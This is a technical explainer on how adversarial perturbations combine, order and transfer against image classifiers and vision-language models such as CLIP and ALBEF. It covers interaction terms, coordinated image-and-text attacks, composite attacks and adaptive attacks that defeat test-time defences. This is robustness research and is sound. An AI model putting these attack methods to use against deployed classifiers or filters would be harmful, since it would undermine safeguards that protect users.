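# Combining adversarial perturbations: adding them, ordering them, and carrying them across models

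## When do separately made perturbations reinforce each other, and when do they cancel?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, such as an image, chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Suppose δ₁ and δ₂ are two such perturbations, made independently for the same image x and the same classifier. Adding both to x may do more damage than the sum of their separate effects, less than that sum, or even less than the stronger perturbation does alone. To a good approximation, the outcome depends on a single number that can be derived in a few lines.

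### The interaction term

Let f be any smooth quantity the attacker wants to move. It could be the loss, which is the penalty that training minimises and which grows as the model's answer gets worse. It could also be the score by which the right label leads its rivals. Close to x, a Taylor expansion gives

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient, the vector of first derivatives, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The term gᵀδ is slope times distance. The quadratic term corrects for the change in slope over that distance.

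Put δ₁ + δ₂ in place of δ. The slope part splits cleanly into two. The quadratic part expands the way (a + b)² does, and leaves something over:

½ (δ₁ + δ₂)ᵀH(δ₁ + δ₂) = ½ δ₁ᵀHδ₁ + ½ δ₂ᵀHδ₂ + δ₁ᵀHδ₂

Write E(δ) for the effect of a perturbation, f(x + δ) − f(x). Then

E(δ₁ + δ₂) ≈ E(δ₁) + E(δ₂) + δ₁ᵀHδ₂

The last piece is the interaction term, since each perturbation's separate effect already includes its own curvature. Adding δ₁ changes the gradient from g to roughly g + Hδ₁. So δ₂ acts on a different gradient from the one its maker measured, which changes its effect by δ₂ᵀHδ₁, the interaction term.

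For larger perturbations the expansion breaks down, but anyone who can run the model can still measure the interaction directly, with four evaluations:

f(x + δ₁ + δ₂) − f(x + δ₁) − f(x + δ₂) + f(x)

This version matters in practice because many image classifiers use units that are linear on either side of a kink, so the second derivatives of their raw scores are zero almost everywhere. Perturbations interact in those scores only when they push units across their kinks, which the Hessian at x does not capture.

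If f is the loss, which the attacker wants to raise, a positive interaction means reinforcement and a negative one means cancellation. The sign depends on the directions in which the loss curves. Along a direction of upward curvature, the contribution is positive if the two perturbations move the same way and negative if they move opposite ways. Downward curvature reverses this. The interaction is the sum of these contributions, weighted by the strength of each curvature. It is negligible when the model is close to linear or when H does not couple the directions the two perturbations use. Halving both perturbations halves their slope effects but cuts the interaction to a quarter.

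The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right label. If the raw class scores respond linearly to small changes in the input, this loss curves only in the step that turns scores into probabilities. The interaction term is then the covariance between the two perturbations' score changes, weighted by the model's current probabilities. Perturbations therefore reinforce each other when they favour the same wrong answer and partly cancel when they favour different ones. For example, suppose the model gives the wrong labels "dog" and "truck" a probability of 0.2 each. If both perturbations raise only the dog score by one unit, the interaction is 0.2 × 0.8 = +0.16. If one raises only the dog score and the other only the truck score, again by one unit, the interaction is −0.2 × 0.2 = −0.04.

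Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* that this loss has a positive semidefinite Hessian H, so δᵀHδ cannot be negative for any single perturbation δ. For two different perturbations, however, δ₁ᵀHδ₂ can be positive or negative. In the extreme case, δ₂ = −δ₁ and the second perturbation removes the first.

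### A worked example, and what the budget does to it

Suppose the correct label leads by 1.0, and the model's prediction flips once that lead falls below 0. Each of two perturbations alone lowers the lead by 0.7, to 0.3, so neither flips the prediction. In a linear model the perturbations don't interact, so adding them lowers the lead by 1.4, to −0.4, and the prediction flips.

An attack has a budget, which is the largest perturbation the rules allow. The sum of two full-size perturbations can be twice that size, and an attacker must then halve it to stay within the budget. The halved sum lowers the score by 0.7, exactly as much as each perturbation did by itself, so the apparent gain from adding them came entirely from exceeding the budget.

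Here f is the score the attacker wants to lower, so a positive interaction works against the attack. With an interaction of +0.5, the full-size sum gives a score of 1.0 − 0.7 − 0.7 + 0.5 = 0.1, and the label stays the same even though the perturbation is twice the permitted size. The table also includes the opposite case. Its last column is calculated on the assumption that each separate drop of 0.7 comes entirely from the slope, so halving the sum halves the slope effects and quarters the interaction.

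| Interaction | Score after the full-size sum | Score after the sum is halved to fit the budget |
|---|---|---|
| none (linear model) | −0.4 (label flips) | 0.3 |
| +0.5 | 0.1 | 0.425 |
| −0.5 | −0.9 (label flips) | 0.175 |

In the middle row, the combination that stays within the budget leaves the score at 0.425, which is worse for an attacker than using either perturbation alone. The bottom row shows that a helpful interaction makes little difference at this scale. The halved sum would flip the label only if the interaction were more negative than −1.2.

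How much of the combined effect is lost in keeping the sum within the budget depends on how perturbation size is measured. Image attacks commonly limit the change to each pixel, and strong attacks push most pixels up or down to that limit. If two such perturbations push a pixel in the same direction, their sum exceeds the limit and is clipped back to it; if they push in opposite directions, the sum is zero. In both cases the result is the average of the two perturbations, so in a linear model its effect is the average of their effects and never exceeds that of the stronger one. The next section covers a theorem about such mixtures.

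A budget on Euclidean length weakens the sum less. Two perpendicular perturbations of equal length add up to one only √2 times as long, so after rescaling, the sum lowers the score by 1.4/√2, or about 0.99, which is not quite enough to flip the label. This gain is possible only because neither perturbation was the best available. A linear model with a Euclidean budget has a single best direction, so two attackers who both found it would have made the same perturbation.

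Combining two changes requires no clipping when they have separate budgets, as with a change to an image and a change to its accompanying text. Reinforcement and cancellation are therefore easier to isolate in image-and-text attacks than when two perturbations alter the same pixels.

### Interaction inside a single perturbation

The same arithmetic applies to the parts of one perturbation. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) treats the change to each pixel as a player in a cooperative game. The payoff v(S) for a set of pixels S is the highest wrong label's score minus the right label's score when only the pixels in S are changed. A player's Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint payoff, is the average amount that player adds to the payoff over all the orders in which the players could join.

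The Shapley interaction between pixels a and b compares two quantities. One is the value of the pair when a and b always appear together, as if they were one player. The other is the sum of what each is worth when its partner is always absent. The difference simplifies to an average, over sets S of the other pixels, of

v(S ∪ {a, b}) − v(S ∪ {a}) − v(S ∪ {b}) + v(S)

This is the four-evaluation formula from above, averaged over contexts. Zhang and Wang's group describe a positive value as "1+1>2" and a negative one as "1+1<2". To second order, the interaction between pixels a and b is δ_a H_ab δ_b, where H_ab is the Hessian entry for that pair. Zhang and colleagues then show that the sum over all pairs, including each pixel paired with itself, is δᵀHδ, so the game-theoretic measure and the Taylor expansion describe the same thing. If δ is the sum of two separately made perturbations, δᵀHδ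 equals twice their interaction term plus the interactions within each.

Computing every pairwise interaction exactly is infeasible for a real image. The average over all pairs takes much less computation, because it depends only on how much each unit contributes when added last compared with when added first. Even so, Wang's group built attacks using a grid of 16 × 16 patches instead of individual pixels.

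Attacks that take many small steps produce more interaction than attacks that take one large step, because a multi-step attack recomputes the gradient as it goes and so drifts towards directions in which the loss curves upward. In the limit of infinitely many tiny steps with total strength s, it multiplies the part of the gradient along a direction of curvature λ by (e^(sλ) − 1)/λ, while a single step of the same strength multiplies every part by s. With s = 1, a curvature of 2 gives a factor of about 3.2 and a curvature of −2 gives about 0.43, compared with 1 for the single step. The derivation drops terms beyond second order, ignores clipping, and assumes that the perturbation pushes no unit across a kink in its activation function. The last assumption is strong, since crossing kinks is a large part of what makes a deep network non-linear.

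The measure is interesting because it is linked to transfer, meaning that a perturbation built on one model also works on another. Wang and colleagues built perturbations on four networks trained on the ImageNet photograph collection (two ResNets and two DenseNets, standard designs) and tested each on networks of the other family. In the source and target pairs they plotted, perturbations with more interaction on the source network tended to move the target network's scores less. I would not rely too heavily on those plots alone, because each point averages over all the test images at one setting of the attack, and the later paper gives the number of images as 50.

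The stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Wang's group deliberately reduced the interaction by adding a penalty on it to a standard multi-step attack, with a budget of 16/255 per pixel. They measured how often the resulting perturbations fooled networks they were not built on. For perturbations built on DenseNet-201 and tested on Inception-v4, the penalty raised the success rate from 37.6% to 63.0%. For those built on ResNet-34 and tested on ResNet-152, it raised the rate from 59.6% to 85.1%. Against an Inception-v3 network trained on adversarial examples to resist them, the rate about tripled but stayed low, rising from 9.8% to 29.8%.

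When the same group built a perturbation on three networks at once, the interaction penalty raised success on the unseen Inception-ResNet-v2 from 59.1% to 78.4%, but lowered it on ResNet-152, one of the three source networks, from 99.9% to 94.1%. This would be expected if interaction is fitted to the curvature of particular models, so that it helps the attack on those models and hurts it on others. Zhang and colleagues' proof of the link between interaction and transfer rests on assumptions about how different networks rank incorrect classes, but the experimental result does not depend on that proof. A separate section discusses why transfer happens at all.

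This suggests that relying on perturbations to reinforce each other trades away some transferability, because the reinforcement depends on the Hessian of the model they were built on. If each perturbation does some damage alone, less of the combined effect is at risk when the model changes.

### Changing the image and the text together

Vision-language models take a picture and a piece of text and judge, for example, whether they match. An attacker can alter both, but alterations made separately can interfere with each other. Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022) studied this in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, allowing image changes of 2/255 per pixel and the replacement of one word. Their opening example is from visual entailment, the task of deciding whether a picture supports a sentence. Changing only the image switched the model's verdict from "entailment" to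 "contradiction", but the attack failed when an independently made change to the sentence was added. They call this a "1+1<1" effect.

Changing the sentence or the image moves the model's internal representation of the pair in some direction. When the two attacks ran independently, the angles between these directions ranged from 0 to 180 degrees, so in a fair share of pairs the two changes worked against each other. Co-Attack changes the word first, then optimises the image change using the altered sentence. With this method, most of the angles fell below 90 degrees. This is a limited form of joint optimisation, which means building the changes together, since Co-Attack doesn't revise the word after the image changes.

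On visual entailment, the cancellation also lowers the overall success rate. Against the model ALBEF, an image-only attack succeeded 77.30% of the time, two independently made perturbations together 70.57%, and Co-Attack, which coordinates the two, 79.27%. Against a similar model, TCL, the rates were 72.47%, 66.46% and 76.43%. Adding a second, independently made perturbation therefore lowered the success rate by six or seven points, while coordinating the two raised it to two to four points above that of the image-only attack.

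Usually, though, the independent pair did better than either change alone. When the attacks aimed at ALBEF's internal representation instead of its output scores, the pair reached 52.72% on the same task, against 42.28% for the image change and 33.17% for the text change. The pair also generally beat both single changes in image-text retrieval, where the model has to find the caption that belongs to a picture or the picture that belongs to a caption. Co-Attack's advantage over the independent pair in retrieval was uneven. On the Flickr30K collection, it raised the rate at which CLIP failed to rank a right caption first from 64.0% to 73.8%. With ALBEF on the MSCOCO collection, it did slightly worse than the independent pair, 58.84% against 60.54%.

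A success rate counts how often the model is fooled, not how far its score moves, so a pair of perturbations can succeed more often than either one alone without any reinforcement. In the linear example above, each perturbation alone succeeds 0% of the time and the full-size pair succeeds 100% of the time, although the two don't interact. A pair that succeeds less often than one of its parts is much better evidence of cancellation, because adding the other part must have stopped some inputs from fooling the model. The visual entailment figures show cancellation by this test, but most of the retrieval figures are inconclusive.

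A year later, *Set-level Guidance Attack* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared the separate and joint versions and also tested them on other models. The table gives the success rates (%) on Flickr30K of attacks built on ALBEF, where the model's task is to rank a correct caption first.

| Attack built on ALBEF | Tested on ALBEF | Tested on TCL | Tested on CLIP (transformer version) |
|---|---|---|---|
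| Image only | 52.5 | 3.1 | 9.0 |
| Text only | 11.6 | 12.6 | 29.3 |
| Separate pair | 65.7 | 17.6 | 31.2 |
| Co-Attack | 77.2 | 15.2 | 23.6 |
| Set-level Guidance Attack | 97.2 | 45.4 | 33.4 |

Co-Attack does better than the separate pair by more than eleven points on the model it was built for. It does worse than the separate pair on the other two models, and on CLIP it does worse than even the text change alone. The two methods may choose different replacement words, so this comparison doesn't isolate cancellation. But the results fit the pattern in the interaction-penalty experiments, where coordination tuned to one model's curvature transfers poorly to others. Coordination can also do worse on the model it was built for. For attacks built and tested on TCL, the separate pair reached 84.7% and Co-Attack 77.9%, about the same as the image change alone.

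A picture in these collections has about five correct captions. Co-Attack pushes the picture away from one of them, but on a new model the picture often lands near another. Lu and colleagues traced many of the transfer failures to this. Their method pushes the picture away from all its captions at once, at five image sizes, and then revises the text against the altered picture. This improved transfer a great deal between ALBEF and TCL, which share an architecture, but only a little between ALBEF and CLIP.

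Momentum, which averages gradients over successive steps, is one of the methods that reduce interaction, according to the game-theoretic analysis. In the same experiments, adding momentum to Co-Attack cut success on ALBEF from 77.2% to 64.9% but raised transfer to TCL from 15.2% to 25.4%. Adding it to the separate pair lowered both figures. These results are at least consistent with the idea that the coordinated attack had more model-specific interaction to remove.

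In *VLATTACK* (Yin, Ye and colleagues, 2023), the attacker can inspect a public pre-trained model but can only query the version that someone else has fine-tuned from it. The attack first changes the image alone. If that fails, it tries a text change with the clean image. It combines the two only if both fail, updating the image in response to one candidate text after another. On visual question answering with the model OFA, the image attack alone succeeded 54.05% of the time, the text attack alone 10.22%, and the full procedure 78.82%.

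Because the procedure stops at the first success, it will nearly always look better than its parts, so its higher success rate is weaker evidence of reinforcement than it seems. But even if the image attack and the text attack never fooled the model on the same question, together they would account for only 64.27% of the questions, so the remaining 14 or 15 points must have needed the combined stage. With BLIP on the same task, the corresponding surplus is under three points (48.78%, against 25.04% and 21.04%), and with ViLT this calculation shows no surplus. Yin and colleagues also tried pairing the finished image change with each finished text change and querying the model. This improved on the single-modality stages, so separately made changes do sometimes add up, but updating the image jointly improved the results further.

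Some attacks described as joint image-and-text attacks don't belong in this comparison. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, August 2026) describes a search that evolves a population of image perturbations alongside a population of text representations. The text representations serve only to steer the image away from its original meaning. The model's text input is unchanged, so there is no second perturbation for the image perturbation to reinforce or cancel.

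### Cancelling an attack on purpose

If an attacker can spoil an attack by adding a second perturbation, a defender can try to do the same deliberately. The defender adds a counter-perturbation to each incoming image, which may or may not carry an attack, and classifies the result. Because the defender does not know the right label, they cannot simply run the attack backwards.

Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Improving Transformation-based Defenses against Adversarial Examples with First-order Perturbations*, got around this by picking several labels at random, making a small one-step perturbation for each, adding the perturbations together and clipping the sum to a budget. They illustrate the effect of single perturbations with two attacked images, a ship and a frog, from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The network had mislabeled each image with 99% confidence. They applied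 eight small perturbations, four to each image, one at a time. All eight cut the wrong label's probability to 32% or less and raised the right label's, but only three made the right label the most probable. In several of the other cases, the network chose a new wrong label.

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, proposed a more deliberate version called Hedge Defense. It searches for the perturbation that maximises the sum of the losses for all classes, so it attacks the right label along with the wrong ones. They argue that adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples so that it resists them, flattens the loss around the right label but leaves it steep around the others, so the perturbation raises the losses for the wrong labels more, which favours the right label.

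They tested it on CIFAR-10 against nine attacks, giving attacker and defender the same budget of 8/255. For the strongest model, robust accuracy (the share of images still classified correctly under attack) against the AutoAttack suite rose from 66.16% to 72.66%. Random noise of the same size raised it only to 67.76%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 91.10% to 90.62%. The gain in robust accuracy was smaller, from 66.15% to 68.61%, when an image counted as correct only if all nine attacks failed on it.

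How much Hedge Defense helped depended on the attack. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so its results sit just past the decision boundary. On the same model, Hedge Defense raised accuracy against FAB from 66.70% to 82.28%. Against PGD (projected gradient descent), which keeps raising the loss until its steps run out, accuracy rose only from 69.16% to 71.43%. The difference was largest for an ordinary network with no adversarial training. Random noise raised its accuracy against FAB from 0.04% to 84.37%, but its accuracy against PGD stayed at zero. In terms of the worked example, an attack that leaves the score at −0.01 is easy to cancel with almost any other perturbation, unlike one that leaves it at −0.5.

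Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, defended classifiers using a signal that needs no label. They trained a small extra network to recognise when two cropped or recoloured views come from the same picture. Attacks on the classifier also disrupted this ability, although they weren't designed to. The defence searches for a perturbation that restores it. The paper reports gains in robust accuracy of over 7.5 points on CIFAR-10, 5.5 on CIFAR-100, 11.8 on the house-number dataset SVHN and 3.0 on ImageNet.

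Mao and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the defence. Such an attacker would have to fool the classifier and keep the views consistent within one perturbation budget, and so should do each less well. Mao and colleagues concluded that the attacker loses whether or not the attack accounts for the defence. This argument is reasonable, but it concerns what the best attack could achieve, so the only way to test it is to search for better attacks.

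*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) evaluates nine defences that run an optimisation while classifying. Seven of them alter the input before the classifier sees it, including Hedge Defense, the reverse attacks of Mao's group, and the anti-adversary layer of Alfarra and colleagues, which nudges each input towards the label the model already predicts. The table shows robust accuracy for these three on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The "static model" is the same classifier with the defence switched off.

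| Defence | Reported by its makers | Measured by Croce and colleagues | Static model | Running time, relative to the static model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge Defense | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46 times |
| Reverse attacks | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407 times |
| Anti-adversary layer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8 times |

None of the three defences improved on the model it was meant to protect, and two made it slightly worse. (The evaluation of reverse attacks used batches of 50 images, while the original used 512.) Across all nine defences, every reported figure was too high, and four weakened a classifier that was already robust. A few raised accuracy, but mostly from near zero. One raised it from 0.0% to 33.7%, far below what ordinary adversarial training achieves with a fraction of the computation.

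The attacks that did this were ordinary. Against Hedge Defense, Croce and colleagues built strong perturbations on the static model and carried them over, and they also attacked the defended model directly, using approximate gradients averaged over its random choices. An attack that uses only the predicted label broke the anti-adversary layer. Earlier results were optimistic partly because of how the standard test suite, AutoAttack, works. For another of the nine defences, which alters the network's computation instead of its input, perturbations carried over from AutoAttack left accuracy at 60.9%, while perturbations that kept increasing the loss lowered it to 52.2%. AutoAttack returns the clean image when it fails, and it does not strengthen an error once it has found one. Many of the images in that transfer test were therefore unaltered, and others had barely crossed the decision boundary.

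The expansion explains why cancellation is much harder to rely on once the attacker knows about it. The defender computes the counter-perturbation r from the image it receives. If δ is fixed, the defender can choose r so that the interaction and r's own effect both favour the right label. But an attacker who knows the rule for computing r can search for the δ that maximises the loss at x + δ + r(x + δ), treating the counter-perturbation as one more layer of the model.

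## Does mixing kinds of change, or changing their order, make an attack stronger?

Different kinds of change may interfere with each other less than two perturbations added to the same pixels. For example, an attacker could rotate a photograph by a few degrees, shift its colours and then add noise. But if each step gets a full budget, some of the extra damage may simply come from the larger total change.

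To compare single and mixed perturbations fairly, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) defined two attackers in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. The union adversary chooses between two kinds of perturbation for each image, using whichever does more damage. The affine adversary can apply both to the same image but must split its budget, with a fraction β for one kind and 1 − β for the other. At β = 0.5, for example, it can rotate an image by up to half the permitted angle and then add half-strength noise. Because it can choose a new β for every image, including 0 or 1, the affine adversary can do anything the union adversary does, and whether it can do more damage depends on which kinds of perturbation it mixes.

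### Two kinds of noise

The usual ℓ∞ budget limits how much each pixel can change. An ℓ1 budget limits the total change across all pixels, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot.

Against a linear classifier, mixing the two gains nothing, for the same reason that averaging two perturbations doesn't. Let m be the largest drop in the right label's score that any permitted perturbation of either kind can cause. A mixture βr₁ + (1 − β)r₂, where r₁ and r₂ each stay within their own full budgets, lowers the score by

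β × (drop from r₁) + (1 − β) × (drop from r₂) ≤ βm + (1 − β)m = m

The union adversary already achieves m with one kind of noise. The argument holds for any data and for any network that is linear across the region the perturbations can reach.

### Noise and rotation

The argument fails for rotations, because using half the budget no longer produces half the effect. For example, turning a picture by 15° can change a given pixel as much as turning it by 30°.

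Tramèr and Boneh prove that mixing noise with rotations or shifts makes the attack stronger here, even against a linear classifier. They use a simplified image in which one feature, x₀, carries more weight than any other. Rotating or shifting the image swaps x₀ with the feature at one of N positions, where N is the budget for this attack. Their proof constructs an image that only a mixture can get misclassified. On a scale where full-strength noise lowers the classifier's score by 1.0, this image starts at 1.1. The most damaging swap also lowers the score by 1.0, so either attack alone leaves a score of 0.1 and the label doesn't change.

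But the most damaging swap is with the nearest position, which takes a budget of only 2 out of N. For shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, N is 49, so the attacker still has 47/49 of the noise budget, enough to lower the score by another 0.96. The final score is 1.1 − 1.0 − 0.96 = −0.86, and the label flips.

Mixing kinds of change can strengthen an attack when one of them has diminishing returns, so that most of its effect comes from the first part of its budget. The size of the gain depends on how one measures half a rotation. Tramèr and Boneh halve the angle and the shift. Measuring a rotation by the number of pixels it alters would instead leave the attacker much less noise to add.

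They tested both predictions on neural networks, using CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The rotation attack could turn an image by up to 30° and shift it by up to three pixels. For each training image, each network had trained on the pure attack that raised its loss most. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

| Data | Kinds of change | Average over the two pure attacks | Union adversary | Affine adversary |
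|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞ noise and rotation | 87.6 | 83.8 | 62.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ noise and rotation | 72.4 | 65.7 | 56.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ noise and ℓ1 noise | 64.1 | 61.1 | 58.0 |

Mixing noise with rotation lowered the models' accuracy by 21 points on MNIST and almost 10 on CIFAR-10. Mixing the two noises lowered it by 3.1 points, which Tramèr and Boneh treat as no gain for the attack. That reading slightly favors their theorem, since 3.1 points is about 31 of the 1,000 test images, but the drop is clearly smaller than with rotation. None of these networks was trained on mixtures, which may have widened the gap in all three rows.

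### Kinds of change that no single model can resist

Why not simply train a model to resist both kinds? For some pairs this is impossible, at least on a toy problem that Tramèr and Boneh borrow from earlier work. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has d + 1 features:

- x₀ equals y with probability p₀, which is at least 0.5, and −y otherwise.
- x₁ to x_d are independent normal variables with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d for some positive constant α.

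Each of the weak features x₁ to x_d carries almost no information about the label when d is large, but with α = 2, the sign of their sum matches the label about 98% of the time.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η can shift every weak feature from mean yη to mean −yη, and an attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 2 can replace x₀ with −x₀. A +1 example after the ℓ∞ attack is statistically identical to a −1 example after the ℓ1 attack, because in both, x₀ follows the distribution for +1 and the weak features follow the distribution for −1. Any answer a classifier gives is therefore wrong for one of them. Its accuracies under these two attacks add up to 1, so its average error against the best attacks of each kind is at least 1/2, no better than that of a classifier that ignores its input.

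Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs mutually exclusive perturbations. Each attack is easy to resist on its own. A classifier that uses only x₀ keeps its accuracy under any ℓ∞ noise smaller than 1, and one that adds up the weak features withstands ℓ1 changes whose size grows with √d.

The conflict between ℓ∞ noise and rotation is almost as severe. In this theorem, x₀ is normally distributed around y, and the average error is at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks like 1/√N. The weak features are interchangeable, so a rotation can only hide x₀ among them. A model can ignore every position where x₀ might end up, but then it relies on features that noise can flip. With α = 2, at least 200 weak features and N = 49, one classifier can have under 10% error against noise and another under 10% against rotation, but any single classifier has an average error of roughly 42.5% or more.

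In the same toy problem, mixing two noises can strengthen an attack if the model is non-linear. With α = 2, an ℓ∞ budget of 1.5η and an ℓ1 budget of 3, a non-linear classifier that uses only the sign of x₀ and the sum of the weak features has an error of at most 35% against the union adversary. The affine adversary uses two thirds of the ℓ∞ budget to move the mean of every weak feature to zero and one third of the ℓ1 budget to set x₀ to zero. Nothing in the input then depends on the label, so every classifier is wrong half the time. This gain comes entirely from non-linearity, as does the interaction term for two added perturbations.

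Tramèr and Boneh point out that real images are much less simple than this, and the conflict they measured on CIFAR-10 was milder. Networks trained separately against each kind of noise reached 71.0% accuracy against ℓ∞ noise and 66.2% against ℓ1 noise. Without any conflict, one network could have reached 66.2% against the union of the two, and the best they trained reached 61.1%. Training against only one kind was the larger danger, since the network that reached 71.0% against ℓ∞ noise reached only 16.4% against ℓ1 noise.

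On MNIST, separate networks trained to resist ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 noise (ℓ2 is ordinary Euclidean length) reached 91.1%, 78.5% and 71.8% accuracy respectively, but the best network trained to resist all three reached only 52.4% when an attack could use any of them. This was partly because the networks learned a shortcut. Most MNIST pixels are black, and training against ℓ∞ noise of 0.3 produces a first layer that largely ignores pixel values below about 0.3. This stops ℓ∞ noise, but an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack could still raise a few pixels above the threshold. Because the gradient below the threshold is close to zero, an attack that follows gradients has almost no information about which pixels to raise.

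The network trained on ℓ∞ noise alone kept 78.1% accuracy against a gradient-based ℓ2 attack but 14.0% against one that uses no gradients. The jointly trained networks learned the same shortcut, so during training they appeared more resistant to ℓ1 and ℓ2 noise than they were.

### Applying changes in sequence

In Tramèr and Boneh's mixtures the rotation always came before the noise. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, made the order part of the attack. Their composite adversarial attack draws on six kinds of change: hue, saturation, brightness, contrast, rotation and ℓ∞ noise. Writing A₁ to A_n for the changes and π for their order, the attacked image is

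A_π(n)( … A_π(2)( A_π(1)(x) ) … )

Apart from the noise, each change has a single adjustable number δ, such as an angle or a multiplier. The attack tunes it by taking small steps in whichever direction raises the loss L, and clips it to the permitted range:

δ ← clip(δ + step × sign(∂L/∂δ))

After ten steps it fixes that change and starts tuning the next one on the altered image.

Many of these operations don't commute, so changing their order changes the resulting image. Take a pixel with value 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding 0.2 of brightness and then multiplying by a contrast factor of 1.3 gives 0.91. Applying the contrast first gives 0.85. The difference of 0.06 is about 15/255, nearly twice the noise budget that Hsiung and colleagues allow on CIFAR-10. Order also affects noise. Rotation recomputes each pixel from its neighbours, which blurs any fine noise already in the image, and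 a contrast change rescales only the noise added before it.

Changes to hue and saturation commute because the two are separate coordinates in the colour system the attack uses. Their order can still affect the result, because the attack fixes the amount of one change before tuning the other.

Hsiung and colleagues used ImageNet to measure how the order of two changes affects an attack's success. The table gives success rates (%) against a network trained on ℓ∞ noise. Noise alone succeeded about 46% of the time.

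| Change paired with noise | Noise second | Noise first |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 72.3 | 64.6 |
| Saturation | 52.4 | 49.1 |
| Rotation | 60.6 | 52.5 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 50.9 |
| Contrast | 58.2 | 48.8 |

Putting the noise second was better every time, by between 3 and 9 points. The likely reason is that noise tuned last fits the exact image the network receives, while noise tuned first has to survive another change. The contrast row supports this. Noise that comes before a contrast change can end up 1.3 times its permitted size, yet it was still the weaker choice. (Against a network with no adversarial training, both orders succeeded on practically every image.)

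### Learning the order

Six changes have 720 possible orders, too many to try on every image, so Hsiung and colleagues use gradients to guide the choice of order. They give every change a weight in every place of the sequence. The weights form a square matrix Z whose rows and columns each sum to 1. Z is a relaxed version of a permutation matrix, in which every weight is 0 or 1 and the weights specify one definite order.

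To evaluate Z, they apply all n changes separately to the original image and average the n results using the weights in the first row. They do the same to the averaged image with the second row, and so on through the last row. The loss on the final blended image varies smoothly with Z, so they can use its gradient to decide which weights to raise. After each update, they take exponentials of the weights and alternately rescale the rows and columns 20 times to bring their sums close to 1 again. They then use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, to turn Z into a definite order. They use the blended image only to choose this order, and the real attack applies the changes one at a time. The attack repeats the process for up to five rounds and stops as soon as the network makes a mistake.

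The learned order raised attack success rates by an average of 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on ImageNet compared with random orders. Against a CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ∞ noise, success rose from 63.8% to 75.5% with the five changes other than noise, and from 87.6% to 95.8% with all six. Both versions had the same budgets, and in the published algorithm the random version also draws a new order every round, so the gain comes from the ordering. The gain was statistically significant for every model across ten repetitions.

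The effect of combining more changes is much harder to interpret, because each change keeps its whole budget. On CIFAR-10, the attack can turn hue to any angle, rotate the image by 10°, scale saturation and contrast by 0.7 to 1.3, shift brightness by 0.2 and add noise of 8/255. The network just mentioned had 87.0% accuracy on clean images, 53.5% under noise alone and 3.7% under all six changes in the learned order. Some of the 50-point fall between noise alone and all six must come from the larger total change, but Hsiung and colleagues did not run the attack on a shared budget, so their results don't show how much. Tramèr and Boneh's affine adversary shared one budget between its changes and gained about 10 points on CIFAR-10, though with different networks and only two kinds of change.

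Hsiung and colleagues also tried tuning all the settings together for a fixed order, but this did worse than tuning them one by one. With all six changes and the scheduled order, joint tuning succeeded against the same network 72.0% of the time, compared with 95.8% for one-by-one tuning. In principle, joint tuning should do at least as well, because it could arrive at the same settings. They explain that more variables make the search harder, so the result reflects the optimiser rather than the strength of the best possible combination. Coordinated image and text attacks show the opposite pattern in many tests, perhaps because they have only two parts to coordinate.

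### Training on composite attacks

Hsiung and colleagues also train models on these sequences, which they call generalised adversarial training (GAT). Training from scratch was unstable, so they start from a network that already resists ℓ∞ noise and continue training it on composite attacks using all six changes. The table shows accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 for the same network design with each kind of training.

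| Attack | Trained on ℓ∞ noise | GAT with learned orders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | 82.1 |
| ℓ∞ noise alone (AutoAttack) | 49.2 | 41.9 |
| Five changes without noise | 21.3 | 66.6 |
| All six changes | 3.7 | 21.8 |

GAT helps a great deal against colour and rotation and moderately against the full sequence, but it lowers accuracy against plain noise by 7 points. The pattern is the same on ImageNet, where accuracy against all six changes rose from 2.8% to 11.8% and accuracy against noise alone fell from 28.9% to 20.9%. The toy theorems predict this kind of trade-off, though in a far more extreme form.

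The order used in training mattered less than the order used in the attack. With random orders, GAT reached 18.8% accuracy against all six changes, 3 percentage points below the version with learned orders, and training took 16 hours instead of 28 on eight GPUs. Tuning the changes to the network mattered more than the training order. When Hsiung and colleagues gave the training images random colour changes and rotations and then ran ordinary adversarial training on a larger network, accuracy against the full sequence was 9.8%, about half of GAT's.

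Defences can also rank differently under composite attacks than under a single kind of attack. Among ten top-ranked CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, the correlation between the rankings under AutoAttack's ℓ∞ noise and under composite attacks was below 0.4.

### Chaining existing attacks

*DAASH* (Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues, 2025) chains whole attacks rather than kinds of change, as the composite attack does. Each stage runs ten published noise attacks on the current image and passes a weighted average of the ten results to the next stage. Each stage has its own weights, which the method learns by gradient descent on a loss with two terms. These are the network's confidence in the right label and the drop in similarity to the original picture, as measured by SSIM, an index that compares brightness, contrast and structure and reaches 100 for identical images.

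They tested it on adversarially trained networks, both without cleaning up the images and with each of four kinds of clean-up a defender might use, such as JPEG compression. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-100, averaged over these five conditions.

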